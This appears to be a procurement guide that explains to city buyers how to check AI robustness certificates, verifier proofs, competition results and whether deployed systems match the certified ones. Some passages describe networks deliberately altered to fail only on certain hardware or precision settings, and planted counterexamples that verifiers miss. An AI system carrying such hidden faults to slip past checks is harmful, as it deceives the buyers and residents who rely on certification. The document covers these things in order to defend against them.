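This is much easier to certify than general robustness because the laboratory knows whether it held up a mask or a face, so nobody disputes the right answer. The laboratory can also reuse the fakes it builds to test the next product. It tests the phone and the software together, as a resident would use them, so there is less doubt about which system the result describes. For the pothole network, someone first has to decide which rain, roads and mistakes count.

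ISO/IEC 30107-3 has no pass mark, so certification schemes such as that of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for secure login, set their own. The test covers only attacks made in front of the camera, not fake video fed directly into the software. A system that passes may also fail against better masks made later.

This well-developed test is for a kind of system that the AI Act largely does not regulate. Annex III excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be, so for the parking permits, the city itself would have to ask for the accredited report.

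### Who checks the assessors?

A city that lacks the expertise to judge a neural network will also struggle to judge the company that assessed it. The supplier usually chooses and pays that company, and can hire a different one if it seems too strict.

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted over 524 companies in the British market for AI assurance, meaning checks on whether AI systems can be trusted. It estimated that they contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024 and that this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035. Independent assessors make up a relatively small part of the market, although the department considers their role vital. The roadmap includes a chapter on ways to support high-quality services.

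The usual remedy is accreditation, but an accreditation body needs a defined method to judge a laboratory against. It has one for tests with silicone masks. For general robustness it has at best the partial methods in the 24029 series, so a buyer who insists on an accredited "robustness laboratory" can't expect many bids. Buyers can more realistically require accreditation for a named test and ask for the full method and results for everything else.

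British buyers should also be careful about citing the roadmap as current policy. The government website now labels it as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government, which leaves unclear whether the policy still applies. The roadmap is still useful as a description of the market, but a buyer who wants to rely on its commitments should ask the department whether they still stand.

### What a buyer can check in an hour

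A buyer can do all of the following checks without knowing anything about neural networks. Suppose the pothole supplier attaches a short test report and, in front of it, a one-page "Certificate of AI Robustness" with an accreditation body's logo.

| Check | Where to look | What the city finds in this invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Letterhead and company register | A private laboratory, which the supplier paid |
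| Accreditation scope | The accreditation body's website, under the laboratory's number | Vibration tests on camera housings, and nothing on neural networks |
| Product version | The certificate, next to the bid | Version 3.1, while the bid offers version 3.4 |
| Date | The date of the tests, which may be well before the date of issue | May 2025, before the supplier last retrained the network |
| Property tested | The name and description of the test method | Accuracy under random noise, with no deliberate attacks |
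| Conditions | The test report | 500 photographs of dry asphalt, processed on a workstation |
| Threshold | The test report, including who set the threshold and when | A drop of at most 15 points, which the supplier set on an unknown date |

Doing the checks in this order saves time, because the first four take perhaps twenty minutes and here already show that the accreditation doesn't cover the test and that the laboratory tested a different version. For a certificate from a notified body, the city should compare the designation codes with the type of system. If the bidder claims a presumption of conformity, the city should look for the standard in the Official Journal and check which articles of the Act it covers.

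The network may still be the best one available. The city can send the supplier the third column and ask for a list of changes since version 3.1, any results for wet roads and cobblestones, and the measured drop that was reported only as a "pass". The 15-point threshold hardly matters if the drop was two points.

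## What does a mathematical proof of robustness establish?

The laboratory report in that invented example covers only the noisy photographs the laboratory tested. To support a claim about every alteration within a stated limit, a supplier can use a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network has a given property for all inputs in a defined set.

### A proof small enough to check by hand

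Suppose a "photograph" has only two colour values, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. A toy network computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

margin = h₂ − 2h₁ − 0.3

and outputs "no defect" if the margin is above zero and "defect" otherwise. The step max(0, …), which engineers call a ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For the input (0.5, 0.5), h₁ is 0, h₂ is 1 and the margin is 0.7, so the answer is "no defect". Does the answer stay the same if each value can move by up to e?

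Interval bound propagation answers this by sending ranges through the network instead of single numbers. With e = 0.1, both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Their difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.2. Their sum, and therefore h₂, lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The margin can't be lower than the smallest h₂ combined with the largest h₁ would make it:

0.8 − 2 × 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.1

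This is above zero, so every input in the range gets "no defect". A few lines of arithmetic have covered infinitely many inputs.

With e = 0.15, the same calculation gives 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.2, which doesn't prove whether the network is stable. The true minimum is 0.1, so it is stable. The calculated value is too low because it combines h₂ = 0.7, which occurs only when both inputs are 0.35, with h₁ = 0.3, which occurs only when x₁ is 0.65 and x₂ is 0.35. No input produces both values, but interval bounds treat h₁ and h₂ as independent.

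With e = 0.2, the network fails. The input (0.7, 0.3) gives h₁ = 0.4, h₂ = 1 and a margin of −0.1, so the answer changes to "defect".

| Largest change e | Lower bound from intervals | True minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | proof |
| 0.15 | −0.2 | 0.1 | inconclusive |
| 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.1 | counterexample at (0.7, 0.3) |

The certified radius is how far the input can change before the proof no longer guarantees the same output. Intervals give a certified radius of just under 0.117 here, although the output stays the same for every e below 0.175. The intervals are wider than necessary, and the excess builds up from layer to layer. In a network with many layers, plain intervals therefore usually prove very little unless the developer trained the network to keep them narrow.

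### How verifiers close the gap, and what it costs

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it reports as true is true, and as complete if it reports every true property as true. Interval bound propagation is sound but not complete, as the middle row of the table shows.

One improvement is to keep the inputs in the formula for longer. With e = 0.15, the difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.3 and 0.3, and on that range h₁ never exceeds the straight line (x₁ − x₂ + 0.3) / 2. Putting the line in place of h₁ gives

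margin ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 0.3) − 0.3 = 2x₂ − 0.6

Since x₂ is at least 0.35, the margin is at least 0.1, and the proof succeeds. The verifier α,β-CROWN builds on such linear bounds. It won the 2026 round of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

Straight-line bounds also become loose in networks with many layers. Branch-and-bound methods therefore split the problem into cases until a quickly computed bound is tight enough for each one. The toy network needs only two cases. If x₁ is at most x₂, then h₁ is 0 and the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.3, which is at least 0.4. If x₁ is larger, the margin is 3x₂ − x₁ − 0.3, which is at least 3 × 0.35 − 0.65 − 0.3 = 0.1. These cases cover every input, so the proof is complete.

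Each ReLU whose sign is uncertain can double the number of cases, so thirty of them can produce more than a billion. A verifier can split the input ranges instead. Seven smaller boxes would be enough for the toy network, but if each of the 150,528 colour values in a photograph had its range halved once, the number of boxes would be over 45,000 digits long. The French tool PyRAT splits inputs for small problems and ReLUs for larger networks.

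Solver methods hand the cases to general-purpose software. The developer writes the network as a set of linear constraints, with one yes-or-no variable for each uncertain ReLU, and uses the solver to find the lowest possible margin. This approach is complete in principle. However, Szász and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids explosive growth in running time in the worst case. They also warn that the solvers may use shortcuts that break soundness.

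A "complete" verifier with a time limit will still leave some photographs undecided, so the word "complete" in a bid doesn't mean that the supplier got an answer for every photograph. But verifiers have improved. ACAS Xu, a standard test set, contains small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, each with 300 neurons and five inputs. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 three tools decided all 186 checks with a limit of 116 seconds per check.

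A much quicker kind of check only bounds how fast the margin can change. In the toy network, the first layer can stretch a change by a factor of at most √2 and the second by at most √5, so the margin changes by at most √10, or about 3.16, per unit of Euclidean distance. A margin of 0.7 therefore can't reach zero within a distance of 0.7 / 3.16, or about 0.22. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, used a refined version of this check on a test set of 500,000 examples, taking milliseconds per example. In larger networks, the product of the factors overstates the network's sensitivity, so the check fails to certify some inputs that are stable.

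### Randomised smoothing: a certificate from a vote

Randomised smoothing works for networks of any size because it only has to run the network, not analyse its layers. It turns the network into a new classifier, which makes many copies of a photograph, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, runs the network on each copy and outputs the most frequent label.

The certificate applies to this vote, not to the original network. If the supplier certifies the vote over 1,000 noisy copies but delivers the original network because it runs a thousand times faster, the city has no certificate for what it received.

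The certified radius is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A)

where p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse-normal function, which converts a share of a bell curve into a number of standard deviations. For a share of 0.9 it gives about 1.28. With colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the photograph, and changing the photograph moves the whole cloud. The formula assumes the worst case, which is a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of movement, with 90% of the cloud on the winning side. The centre of the cloud is then 1.28 standard deviations (1.28σ) from the boundary, and the winning label keeps its majority until the centre has moved that far. With any other boundary, the label loses votes no faster.

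Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the supplier has to estimate it. Suppose the network classifies 930 of 1,000 noisy copies of a photograph as "no defect". Because 0.93 may overstate p_A, the supplier has to use a lower confidence bound, which is about 0.90 at 99.9% confidence. Even that bound can be too high for up to one photograph in 1,000 on average. Across 500 photographs, the chance of at least one false certificate from sampling error could be as high as 39%. That may be acceptable for potholes, but it is a different kind of guarantee from the case-by-case proof for the toy network, which has no sampling error.

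A radius of 0.32 is also smaller than it sounds. Suppose the camera brightens every colour value in a 224 by 224 photograph by a single grey level out of 255. Nobody would see the difference. The Euclidean size of the change is

√150,528 / 255 ≈ 1.52

which is nearly five times the certified radius. The vote may well still give the right label, but the certificate doesn't cover it.

To certify this one change by taking more samples, the supplier would need about 12 billion noisy copies, all with the same label, at σ = 0.25 and the same confidence. Raising σ to 1 lowers the required p_A to about 0.94, but the noise would then be as large as the whole range from black to white and would leave little of the pothole visible.

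A bidder who certifies a larger distance hasn't necessarily proved more, because the distance rule also determines which changes a proof covers. A proof that allows one step out of 255 under the maximum distance covers the brightened photograph, but not a change of two steps in a single colour value. The smoothing certificate covers a change of up to 81 steps in a single value, but not a change of one step in every value.

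### What "certified accuracy of 60%" means

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the supplier has a certificate that no change up to e alters the label. If certified accuracy is 60% on 500 photographs, 300 of them meet both conditions. The network may have misclassified some of the other 200, and others may have a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

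The invented supplier's "460 of 500" counts photographs whose label stays the same, whether or not that label is correct, so it can be higher than the certified accuracy. If the network labels 15 of the 460 incorrectly, its certified accuracy is 445 out of 500, or 89%.

Each certificate covers only the small neighbourhood of one photograph, so none applies to a photograph that a lorry takes tomorrow. If tomorrow's photographs came from the same source as the test set, the city could estimate that about 60% of them would be certifiable, give or take four percentage points. But this is a sampling estimate, not a proof, and it fails if local streets look different from the test set. If the method is fast enough, the city could check each new photograph to see whether its label is stable, but this would not show whether the label is right.

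Proofs can cover more of the possible inputs when a network has only a few of them. The aircraft networks have five, and the properties in that set cover whole ranges of flight conditions instead of neighbourhoods of single examples. The city can't expect a proof that covers all photographs, but if it ever bought a network that sets traffic lights from four sensor readings, it could reasonably ask for a proof over the full range of readings.

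The competition report gives results for six image networks that their developers trained specifically to be easy to certify, and it describes these networks as state of the art. The images come from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of 32 by 32 pixel images, and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64 by 64 pixel images. Changes to an image are measured by the maximum distance, which is the largest change to any pixel value.

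| Images and largest change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
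| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

These figures are low, even though the pictures are small. Networks trained only for accuracy classify well over 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, so certification at 8/255 greatly reduces ordinary accuracy. The road photographs have 49 times as many colour values as a CIFAR-10 picture. A supplier who claims 90% certified accuracy on full-size photographs may have chosen an extremely small e or an easy task, and should be able to explain which.

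Because of the pictures in the undecided column, nobody knows which of the networks in the first two rows is more robust. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, at 60.28% against 66.04%, but if every undecided picture turned out to be stable, it would have 74.61%, against 72.62% for the other network. The certified figure is a lower bound that depends partly on how long the supplier let the verifier run. Across all six networks, the verifier reached the time limit on 2,994 pictures, after spending nearly 35 days of computing on them without an answer.

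### What the best verifiers can handle

The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 tasks on 467 networks. Each task consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. However, 1,080 of the tasks come from a single set of sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 weights and similar adjustable numbers, or parameters, per network. Without that set, the share falls to 91%. The results also vary a lot between types of network:

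| Test set | Type and number of parameters | Tasks | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence safety | small, fully connected; 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft advice | small, fully connected; 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 pictures | convolutional; 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | transformer; 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
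| The six networks above | convolutional | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic signs | convolutional with two-valued weights; 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGGNet-16 | convolutional; 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers are tiny by current standards and deliberately shallow and narrow, yet the winner left more than a third of their tasks undecided. It solved every task for a network with 138 million parameters, but some of those tasks allow changes to only a single pixel. A claim to have verified a network of that size can therefore be true even if very little has been proved about it.

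The traffic-sign benchmark is closest to the city's problem. The best of its three networks classifies 96.45% of German test signs correctly. No tool proved any of the 45 properties for these networks, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36.

The city cannot learn from any of these percentages what share of its own photographs a verifier would decide. The teams propose the test sets and vote on them, and for some sets they leave out tasks that are too easy. They also know their tools well and set the parameters themselves, and in the 2025 round they did so before the final test sets became public (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

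SuperSimple gives a better indication of what a city could manage. It is a deliberately basic tool, which its developer entered partly to show what non-experts can achieve with modest computers. It decided 1,551 tasks, or 46%. Excluding the sentence classifiers, it decided 32%.

### What if the verifier is wrong?

A false proof is much harder to detect than a false counterexample, which anyone can check by feeding it to the network and looking at the output. When two tools disagree, the competition rules therefore require the one claiming a counterexample to produce it, and the organisers run it through the network. If the counterexample is valid, the tool that claimed a proof loses 150 points, whereas a correct answer would have earned it 10.

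Eight of the 13 tools gave an incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once. Agate, an unfinished tool, had 955 such cases, which its developer attributes at least partly to a late bug in the code that processed its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, an established research tool, had 94, most of them on the sentence classifiers, and α,β-CROWN had one. Vibecheck, which placed second, had none, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. A verifier's results on known cases are therefore better evidence of its reliability than its reputation is.

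A false proof can go unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the Marabou team claimed proofs for all the vision transformer tasks in 2023, and that the claim later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. In 2026 another tool, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 tasks in the SoundnessBench set, and the organisers gave it full marks because nobody had a counterexample.

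ACT's proofs may be correct, but the winner solved only 123 of the same tasks. On the CIFAR-100 pictures, ACT decided 49 of 200, while the winner decided 160. The set also leaves out almost every picture with a known adversarial example, so it is poor at exposing false proofs, as its proposers warn. A cautious buyer would not rely on the 77 proofs that the winner couldn't confirm.

Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to catch this kind of error. They trained networks to make a mistake at a planted point close to an example but resist attack everywhere else nearby, so that the usual search for adversarial examples would miss the planted one. If a verifier reports a proof of robustness for that example, the verifier has a bug. They planted 206 counterexamples in 26 networks and found bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. On a 60-task version at the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT gave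 eight incorrect answers and α,β-CROWN gave one.

Other tests use problems with known answers. One competition set turns 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable, into networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) introduces 912 pieces of neural network code for testing general software verifiers in a similar way.

Such tests can reveal a faulty verifier, but passing them doesn't prove that a verifier is sound. The errors are also rare, so if a bid contains 460 proofs from a tool with a good record, probably few or none are false. The city should still ask for the tool's results on SoundnessBench or a similar set, and ask whether a second, independent tool confirmed the proofs. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN, for instance, aren't fully independent, because they take their bound calculations from the same library and a bug in it could affect both.

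### Checking the proof itself

Instead of trusting the verifier, a buyer can ask it for a proof that another program can check. For the toy network with e = 0.15, the whole proof would be a list like this:

- Case x₁ ≤ x₂: the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.3. Use x₁ ≥ 0.35 and x₂ ≥ 0.35. The result is at least 0.4.
- Case x₁ ≥ x₂: the margin is 3x₂ − x₁ − 0.3. Use x₂ ≥ 0.35 three times and x₁ ≤ 0.65 once. The result is at least 0.1.

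A verifier can take hours to find the right cases for a real network. A checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every input and that the arithmetic is correct, so it can be a short program that experts can inspect. If a bug in the verifier produces a faulty proof, the checker will reject it.

Few suppliers will be able to offer this today. Proof-producing verifiers exist, but Zhou and colleagues point out that each method works only with a particular verifier. Compulsory proofs are still a long-term goal for the competition.

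Independent checking also can't show that the supplier proved the right property, or that the network in the file is the one in the lorries. Murray showed that even a certifier formally proved correct can issue false certificates if it assumes exact arithmetic while the delivered network rounds its numbers. Buyers therefore have reason to ask which parts of a certifier the proof covers. For Murray's own improved certifier, Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, has checked the underlying theory, but the Python program that produced the results has no such proof.

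### What the city needs to rerun a proof

Until checkable proofs are common, the practical alternative is to run the verifier again. The city, or a laboratory working for it, needs the following:

- The exact file with the network's structure and weights. Competition teams use a standard format called ONNX.
- The property file for each photograph. The usual format is VNN-LIB, and its logic is back to front, because the file describes a counterexample. The answer "unsat" means that no counterexample exists, which is good news for the supplier. The city should note the version, because tools read the first version in subtly different ways. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar.
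- The original photographs, their correct labels and the program that prepares them for the network.
- The verifier's exact version, its settings and time limit, the type of computer, and any licences. Several tools need commercial software such as Gurobi or MATLAB.
- The supplier's result for each photograph, including the inconclusive ones.
- For randomised smoothing, also σ, the number of noisy copies, the confidence level and the vote counts. A rerun with new noise will give slightly different radii.

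The units in the property files are worth checking, because a mistake can make a claim seem much stronger than it is. One grey level out of 255 is about 0.0039 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many networks first rescale each colour value, for example by dividing it by 0.225, after which one grey level is about 0.0174. If the file still allows a change of only 0.0039, the proof covers less than a quarter of a grey level. A short script can compare the limits in each file with the photograph and the claimed e.

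A rerun on a slower computer may leave more photographs undecided, which isn't evidence against the supplier. But the supplier should have to explain any counterexample to a property it reported as proved.

Repeating all 500 proofs with the same tool would mostly show that the supplier copied its results correctly. The city would learn more by running 50 of its own photographs, including some of wet cobblestones and real potholes, through a different verifier with the same e. If the network is stable on 46 of the supplier's 50 dry asphalt photographs but only 20 of the city's 50, the supplier's figure was accurate but of little use for judging the network on the city's streets.

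## Is the delivered system the one that was certified?

When the city reruns a supplier's proofs, the verifier reads a network file on a workstation. The small computer on a lorry decodes a camera picture, shrinks it and runs a program built from that file, or perhaps from a later one. So a proof can be correct and still not apply to the lorry, either because the program computes different scores from the same weights or because the weights have changed. Running the same photographs through both systems can reveal different scores, but the city needs other evidence, such as a fingerprint of the file, to show that the weights are the same.

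### Why the same weights can give different scores

A computer stores most fractions only approximately. In double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits, the result of adding three numbers can depend on the order:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

The computer rounds after every addition, and the order of addition changes the intermediate sums it rounds. If the pothole system reports a defect for every score above 0.6, adding from the left gives "defect" and adding from the right gives "no defect".

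A difference in the sixteenth digit rarely matters, but many deployed networks use far fewer digits. If a computer keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Single precision keeps about seven digits, and the 16-bit formats common in deployed networks keep two or three. Cheaper devices often use quantisation, which replaces each number with the nearest of a small set of levels (256 in an 8-bit version).

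The order of the additions can change too. A compiler, which translates the network into fast instructions for a particular chip, merges and reorders steps. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into parts, and the split can depend on the batch size, the number of pictures they process together.

None of this automatically breaks a proof. If every class score in the delivered program stays within d of the exact score, the gap between two scores can shrink by at most 2d. The proof therefore still holds if the proven margin is above 2d. In the toy network, whose output is the margin itself, the lowest margin is 0.1 for input changes of up to 0.15, but only 0.004 for changes of up to 0.174. A program that computes the margin to within 0.01 is certain to keep its label for the smaller changes but not for the larger ones. A verifier would report both as "proved", so that result alone doesn't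 show whether the margin is large enough.

The supplier can avoid this problem by proving that the margin stays above 2d instead of above zero. The proof requires a value of d that holds for every altered photograph, not only the ones the supplier tried.

### Faults that appear only on some computers

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its proofs hold for exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they also hold for the program that runs. To test the difference, they altered a network that classifies handwritten digits so that it would fail only in certain computing environments. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another version, run on a GPU with the software library PyTorch, classified 0.11% correctly when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time.

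They then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on four altered networks. A practically sound verifier would not have proved any image robust on these networks. All ten configurations missed at least two of the four planted faults, and six missed three. One fault that all ten missed did not appear in any of the eight environments tested, so its practical importance is debatable. The other was the precision fault, which reduced accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%. Running the verifier at higher precision would not help, because its results would then match the network in exact arithmetic more closely, and the delivered system does not use exact arithmetic.

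This sabotage requires control of the weights. The city has reason to consider it if the supplier built its product on a network downloaded from the internet. But the result doesn't mean that an honestly trained network fails when it moves to another chip.

Murray searched for false certificates in both single-precision and 16-bit arithmetic. For three normally trained networks in single precision, a search at the standard distances found no certified test image that an allowed change would move into another class. False certificates existed only for changes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002 in Euclidean distance. In 16-bit arithmetic, the search found them at distances of up to 0.009, equivalent to changing a single colour value by only about two grey levels.

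Murray then deliberately altered the weights. The digit network still classified 98.33% of images correctly, but the search refuted 24 of its 9,549 certificates at the standard distance. For a CIFAR-10 network, it refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. These figures are minimums because the search can miss cases.

### How much do honest systems drift?

Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, measured how many labels text classifiers changed after ordinary changes in computing setup, with the weights and text kept fixed. They trained 180 networks and excluded 22 that barely beat guessing. A city might use this kind of network to send residents' letters to the right department.

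Networks are often moved from a GPU in single precision to an ordinary processor with 8-bit quantisation. On average, this changed about 0.3% of labels for a design based on BERT, an established text network, about 2% for two other designs, and 5.6% for a design that compares how likely the whole text is under each possible label. For 10,000 letters, these averages amount to between 30 and 560 changed labels. In the worst single network, 39% of labels changed. Some of the new labels would correct errors, so overall accuracy might hardly change.

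Changing only the batch size never changed a label in 226,104 single-precision comparisons, but in a 16-bit format it moved the probability of one prediction by 56.7 percentage points. If the 8-bit version recalculates its scale for each batch, the other letters in the batch affect the result. Swapping them changed up to about 3.7% of labels in the most sensitive design, which could send a resident's letter to a different department. A fixed scale removes this effect.

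*ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sampled small random alterations around each test input and checked whether compilation changed the label for at most one in 1,000 of them. Of 840 combinations of an input and a compiler, 817 passed, 4 failed and 19 were inconclusive. These results are reassuring, although the tests used random alterations around chosen inputs rather than photographs taken by a lorry.

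Systems that write text can drift more because each word depends on the words before it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, ran a medical language model on one GPU and then on two. The output differed for about 25% of the questions in one collection and 46% in another, though some outputs may differ only in wording. They also searched for small changes to medical images that would make only the multi-GPU version fail. For ResNet-18, an ordinary image network, the search succeeded on 21% to 27% of images. It succeeded on none when they ran a few sensitive layers in higher precision. An attacker who can choose the inputs may therefore be able to exploit differences that are harmless on ordinary photographs.

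A standard test set can also fail to show the effect of quantisation. According to *Recti-Q* (2026), one image network lost 4.02 percentage points of accuracy on sketches after 4-bit quantisation, while its results on familiar images showed no sign of a problem. The effect also depends on the quantisation method. *Assessing the Potential for Catastrophic Failure in Dynamic Post-Training Quantization* (2025) reports a network that scored 87.08% under one quantisation policy and 63.70% under another. That network was unusually fragile, since a baseline network in the same comparison stayed between 87.68% and 87.92%. Still, "8-bit" or "4-bit" in a bid does not fully describe the quantisation, and the city should compare the versions on wet cobblestones as well as on dry asphalt.

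### Certificates that allow for rounding

Murray's own method certifies the program's arithmetic directly. The quick check for the toy network divided the margin by the fastest rate at which the margin can change. Murray's check also subtracts an allowance for rounding, E. With L for the rate and e for the largest change, the condition is

computed margin − L × e − E > 0

If rounding could move the margins by a total of 0.05, the toy network's certified radius would fall from about 0.221 to about 0.206. It is difficult to calculate an E that holds for every input within the radius. Murray's standard method does this from the weights alone, assuming the worst rounding at every layer. A second method also runs the network in double precision and measures how far the results differ, which usually allows a smaller E.

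| Test set | Certified, assuming exact arithmetic | Certified, worst-case rounding | Certified, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion pictures | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Particle physics data | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

Checking for rounding errors can remove almost none of the certificates or more than half of them. The method removes most of these because it can't rule out a rounding problem, so they aren't necessarily false.

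The assumptions matter more to the city than the percentages. The certifier handles fully connected networks with ReLU steps. It assumes that the computer rounds the result of every operation to the nearest value it can store, and it checks that no number can become too large to store. Murray ran the networks one operation at a time on an ordinary processor. The theory doesn't yet cover merged operations, instructions specific to one chip or reduced-precision accelerators, and the method certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. It therefore can't certify a pothole network on a cheap 8-bit chip. Szász and colleagues mention an alternative, fixed-point arithmetic, in which the rounding error of a quantised network can have a known limit.

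### Changes before the picture reaches the network

Even a proof that accounts for every rounding step starts from the 224 by 224 picture, and a mistake in preparing that picture can cause larger errors than rounding. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) compares ways of resizing ultrasound images for the same networks. The average error in head circumference was 49.45 mm when the program squeezed each image into the required shape, and 16.59 mm when it kept the proportions and filled the remaining space with a border.

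Other programs are less sensitive. In one object-detection test, *ML-EXray* (2021) found that a different resizing function changed the accuracy score by only 0.1%, while the wrong colour order or scaling lowered it by up to 4%. *SysNoise* (2023) adds that software libraries decode the same image file slightly differently. The camera matters too. According to *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026), Cidon and colleagues found that 14–17% of images in their experiments were classified differently on different phone models, partly because of compression and image processing.

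Engineers can easily mistake such errors for the effects of quantisation. In *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* (2026), a network that compares satellite pictures from before and after a disaster lost 3.24 percentage points when the developers moved it to a small on-board computer. The drop appeared before they applied 8-bit rounding, and similar networks lost less than 0.4 points at the same stage. The likely cause was that the two programs used different conventions for shifting and resampling the picture data.

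A similar problem can arise with text, because programs often pad short texts to a common length before processing them together. In Kasa and colleagues' tests, changing the padded length changed about one in five of the labels assigned by the GPT-2-based networks, because it also shifted the position numbers of the real words. The BERT-based networks had no such changes. Although the text was the same, the GPT-2-based networks received a different input, which a proof about the original input wouldn't cover.

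### Hashes and signatures: which file does the city have?

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing a single bit of the file produces a different result. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. If the laboratory prints the hash of the tested file in its report, the city can compute the hash of the delivered file and compare the two. This takes seconds on a laptop, and the software is free.

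The hash should come directly from the laboratory, because a supplier that sends the file and the hash together could have replaced both. A match proves only that the files are identical, not that the lorry's program loads this file or uses the certified threshold and preprocessing.

The hashes will often differ for a legitimate reason. The supplier may have certified an ONNX file and then compiled it into a different format for the lorry's chip. The city then needs the hash of each version and a list of the conversions between them. The hashes can show that nobody swapped a file, but not that the conversions preserved the network's behaviour.

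A digital signature also identifies the signer. The supplier signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Signing and checking take little computation, but the supplier has to keep the secret key safe. The signature proves that someone with the key approved this exact file. Because a supplier can also sign a bad or sabotaged network, a second signature from the laboratory, covering both the hash and the test report, would be more useful.

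### Attestation: what did the computer load?

In hardware attestation, a chip with a built-in secret key records the hashes of the software the computer loads and signs the list. The city sends a fresh random number with each request, so the computer can't reuse an old answer, and compares the signed list with the expected one. If the list includes the model file, a match is evidence that this computer loaded the certified file.

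Many PCs and servers have suitable chips, and some data-centre GPUs support a similar check, but a cheap camera computer may not. Maintenance is usually the larger burden, because every legitimate software update changes the expected list.

Attestation does not cover what happens after loading. A program on the approved list could still download a different model later, unless the system also measures that file. Attestation also depends on the chip maker's protections, and researchers with physical access to the machine have broken those protections on several chips. A supplier that runs the network in its own data centre has that access.

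### Proofs that keep the weights secret

Some suppliers refuse to show anyone their weights. A zero-knowledge proof lets them prove a statement about the weights without revealing them. The supplier first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the supplier to one set of weights but keeps them hidden. It can then prove, for example, that the committed network correctly labels 96% of 1,000 agreed photographs. Generating such a proof takes much more computing than running the network.

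The same approach works for robustness. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can prove stability around one input for networks with more than 2.9 million parameters. The supplier needs about five minutes to produce each proof, and the buyer needs ten seconds to check it. At that rate, proofs for 500 photographs would take the supplier about 42 hours to produce and the city less than an hour and a half to check. The network's structure has to be public.

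The rounding problem applies here too, because these proof systems work with whole numbers. Zhong and colleagues convert the network's numbers into scaled integers, so the proof does not automatically apply to a program that uses floating-point numbers. The city also has to check that the lorries use the committed weights. A laboratory with confidential access to the file could do this, or the supplier could attach a proof to every answer, which would take a lot of computation for a pothole detector.

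### Testing a remote service

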